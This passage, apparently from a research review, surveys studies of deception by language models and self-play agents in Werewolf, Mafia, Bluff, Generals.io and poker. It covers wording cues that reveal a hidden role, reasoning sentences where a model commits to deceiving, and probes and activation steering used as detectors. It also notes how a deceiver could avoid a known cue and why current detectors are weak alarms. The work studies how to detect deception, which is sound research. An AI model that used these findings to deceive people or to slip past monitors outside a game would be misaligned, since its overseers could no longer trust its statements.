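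A language model's hidden role can also show in its wording. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 messages from 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf between 12 language models. They compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, leaving out special roles such as the Seer, whose duties affect what they talk about. Five language models identified which side a player was on from a single message 61 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

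More messages made detection easier. Cui and colleagues scored players on their use of emotionally intense words. A randomly chosen werewolf outscored a randomly chosen villager 56 per cent of the time after one turn and 64 per cent after three, although part of the rise may be due to which players were still speaking. Nearly all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". A werewolf that knew about this cue could easily avoid it.

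Cui and colleagues also had six models write messages for the same points in recorded games. When a model was told that it was a werewolf but should speak as a villager, it used more intensifiers and more words expressing certainty than when it was told that it was a villager. The public conversation was identical in both cases, so the hidden role affected the wording. But Cui and colleagues didn't check whether the statements were true or compare the models with human players, so the study can't show whether the models copied these habits from people.

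*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared models with people in Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 games between copies of GPT-4o and 28 games between people, then tried to name the two Mafia members in each. It named at least one correctly in 52.3 per cent of the model transcripts and 58.6 per cent of the human ones, compared with 38 and 40 per cent expected from guessing.

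The evidence is too weak to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive more effectively. Their averages include several transcripts from the same game, each ending on a different day. In the transcripts that end on day two, which cover every game once, the detector succeeded in 18 of 35 model games and 16 of 28 human games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model games also contained about 70 times as many words. The innocent players in those games were also copies of GPT-4o, so the Mafia may have blended in simply because everyone wrote alike.

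### Looking inside the agent

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can look for the point at which it settles on deception. One of Merrill and Srivastava's five settings is the card game Bluff, in which a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. The announcement counts as deceptive if it doesn't match the cards.

Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence a commitment to deception if it raises the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points. For example, a sentence qualifies if 10 of 50 continuations end in a false announcement when the researchers cut the reasoning off just before it, and 35 of 50 do when they cut it off just after it. Testing every sentence would take a lot of computation, so they first search for the earliest point where most endings are deceptive, halving the range each time. They then test more sentences around the largest jump.

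These jumps correspond to something readers can see in the text. When readers saw the reasoning up to just before the commitment sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26 per cent of the examples, compared with 79 per cent when they also saw that sentence.

It is harder to recognise a commitment in an unfamiliar setting without running all the continuations. Merrill and Srivastava trained detectors on four settings and tested them on the fifth. They measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen commitment sentence above another sentence. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Detectors based on the words reached at most 54 per cent, while those based on the model's internal activity, including which earlier words it drew on, reached up to 75.5 per cent.

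So the internal signs carried over from one kind of deception to another much better than the vocabulary did, but they are still too weak for a practical alarm. A detector of about this quality might catch 70 per cent of commitments but also wrongly flag 30 per cent of other sentences. If one sentence in 20 were a commitment, about nine alarms in ten would be false.

The signals seem to be involved in producing the deception, not just accompanying it. In one model, Merrill and Srivastava shifted the activity of a small set of attention heads towards its honest pattern for the first 50 tokens after the cut-off. This reduced deceptive endings from 63 to 52 per cent.

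A self-taught game program doesn't write out its reasoning, so researchers have to interpret its network's activity directly. Straka and colleagues tried this with their Generals.io agent, whose network has 56 attention heads. Most of the heads had no clear interpretation, and many seemed to change function after important events in the game, such as first contact with the enemy.

One head, however, tracked the opposing general. Straka and colleagues divided the board into patches of 3 × 3 cells and recorded which patch this head attended to most in 2,048 self-play games. The table shows how often that patch contained the general or was at most one patch away.

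| Stage of the game | General's own patch | Within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact with the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, general not yet seen | 32% | 79% |
| General seen | 94% | 99% |

Random guessing would pick the exact patch 1.6 per cent of the time and land within one patch of it 12 per cent of the time. The middle row is therefore strong evidence that the network contains information about where the hidden general probably is. It doesn't show that the agent uses this head to choose its moves, because Straka and colleagues didn't alter the head and observe what changed.

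An agent needs a belief about the enemy's position for an honest attack as well as for a feint, so finding that belief doesn't show that the agent has a deceptive plan. Better evidence would be a signal in the agent for where the *opponent* expects the attack, and a test of whether changing that signal changes how often the agent feints. A self-taught agent might not have such a signal. CFR learns to bluff without representing the opponent's beliefs, so researchers could find no deceptive plan in an agent that deceives constantly.

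The same distinction applies in poker. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses small classifiers, called probes, to read a hand's rank and its chance of winning from the activity of a network that models poker games. If a probe shows that the network represents its hand as weak and the network then bets, we can identify the bet as a bluff, but someone who can see the cards could do so without a probe.

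Probes seem more useful for lies in language, where the question is whether a statement contradicts the speaker's own information. But a mismatch doesn't prove that a model is lying, because it may fail to put what it "knows" into words even when this gives it no advantage. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games including an extended version of Kuhn poker, language models' internal activity contained more accurate beliefs about hidden information than their explicit statements did.

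### Testing the same deception from both sources

We can't tell from this evidence whether deception from one source is harder to detect overall. The studies with the clearest detection rates concern people or language models that learned from human text, while the Generals.io study measured beliefs, not deception. The similar figures of 79 per cent for the attention head and 75.5 per cent for commitment sentences measure different things.

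The theory does support the narrower prediction that self-play should remove any sign of bluffing that the training opponents can see and exploit, while imitation should preserve such signs if the data contains them. Researchers could test this in a poker game with several bet sizes by training one policy through self-play and another on records of human hands that include the players' cards. They would have to match how often the two policies bluff, since a detector can do better just because bluffs are more common. They could then train the same detector on each policy's public betting and compare how many bluffs it catches at the same rate of false alarms.
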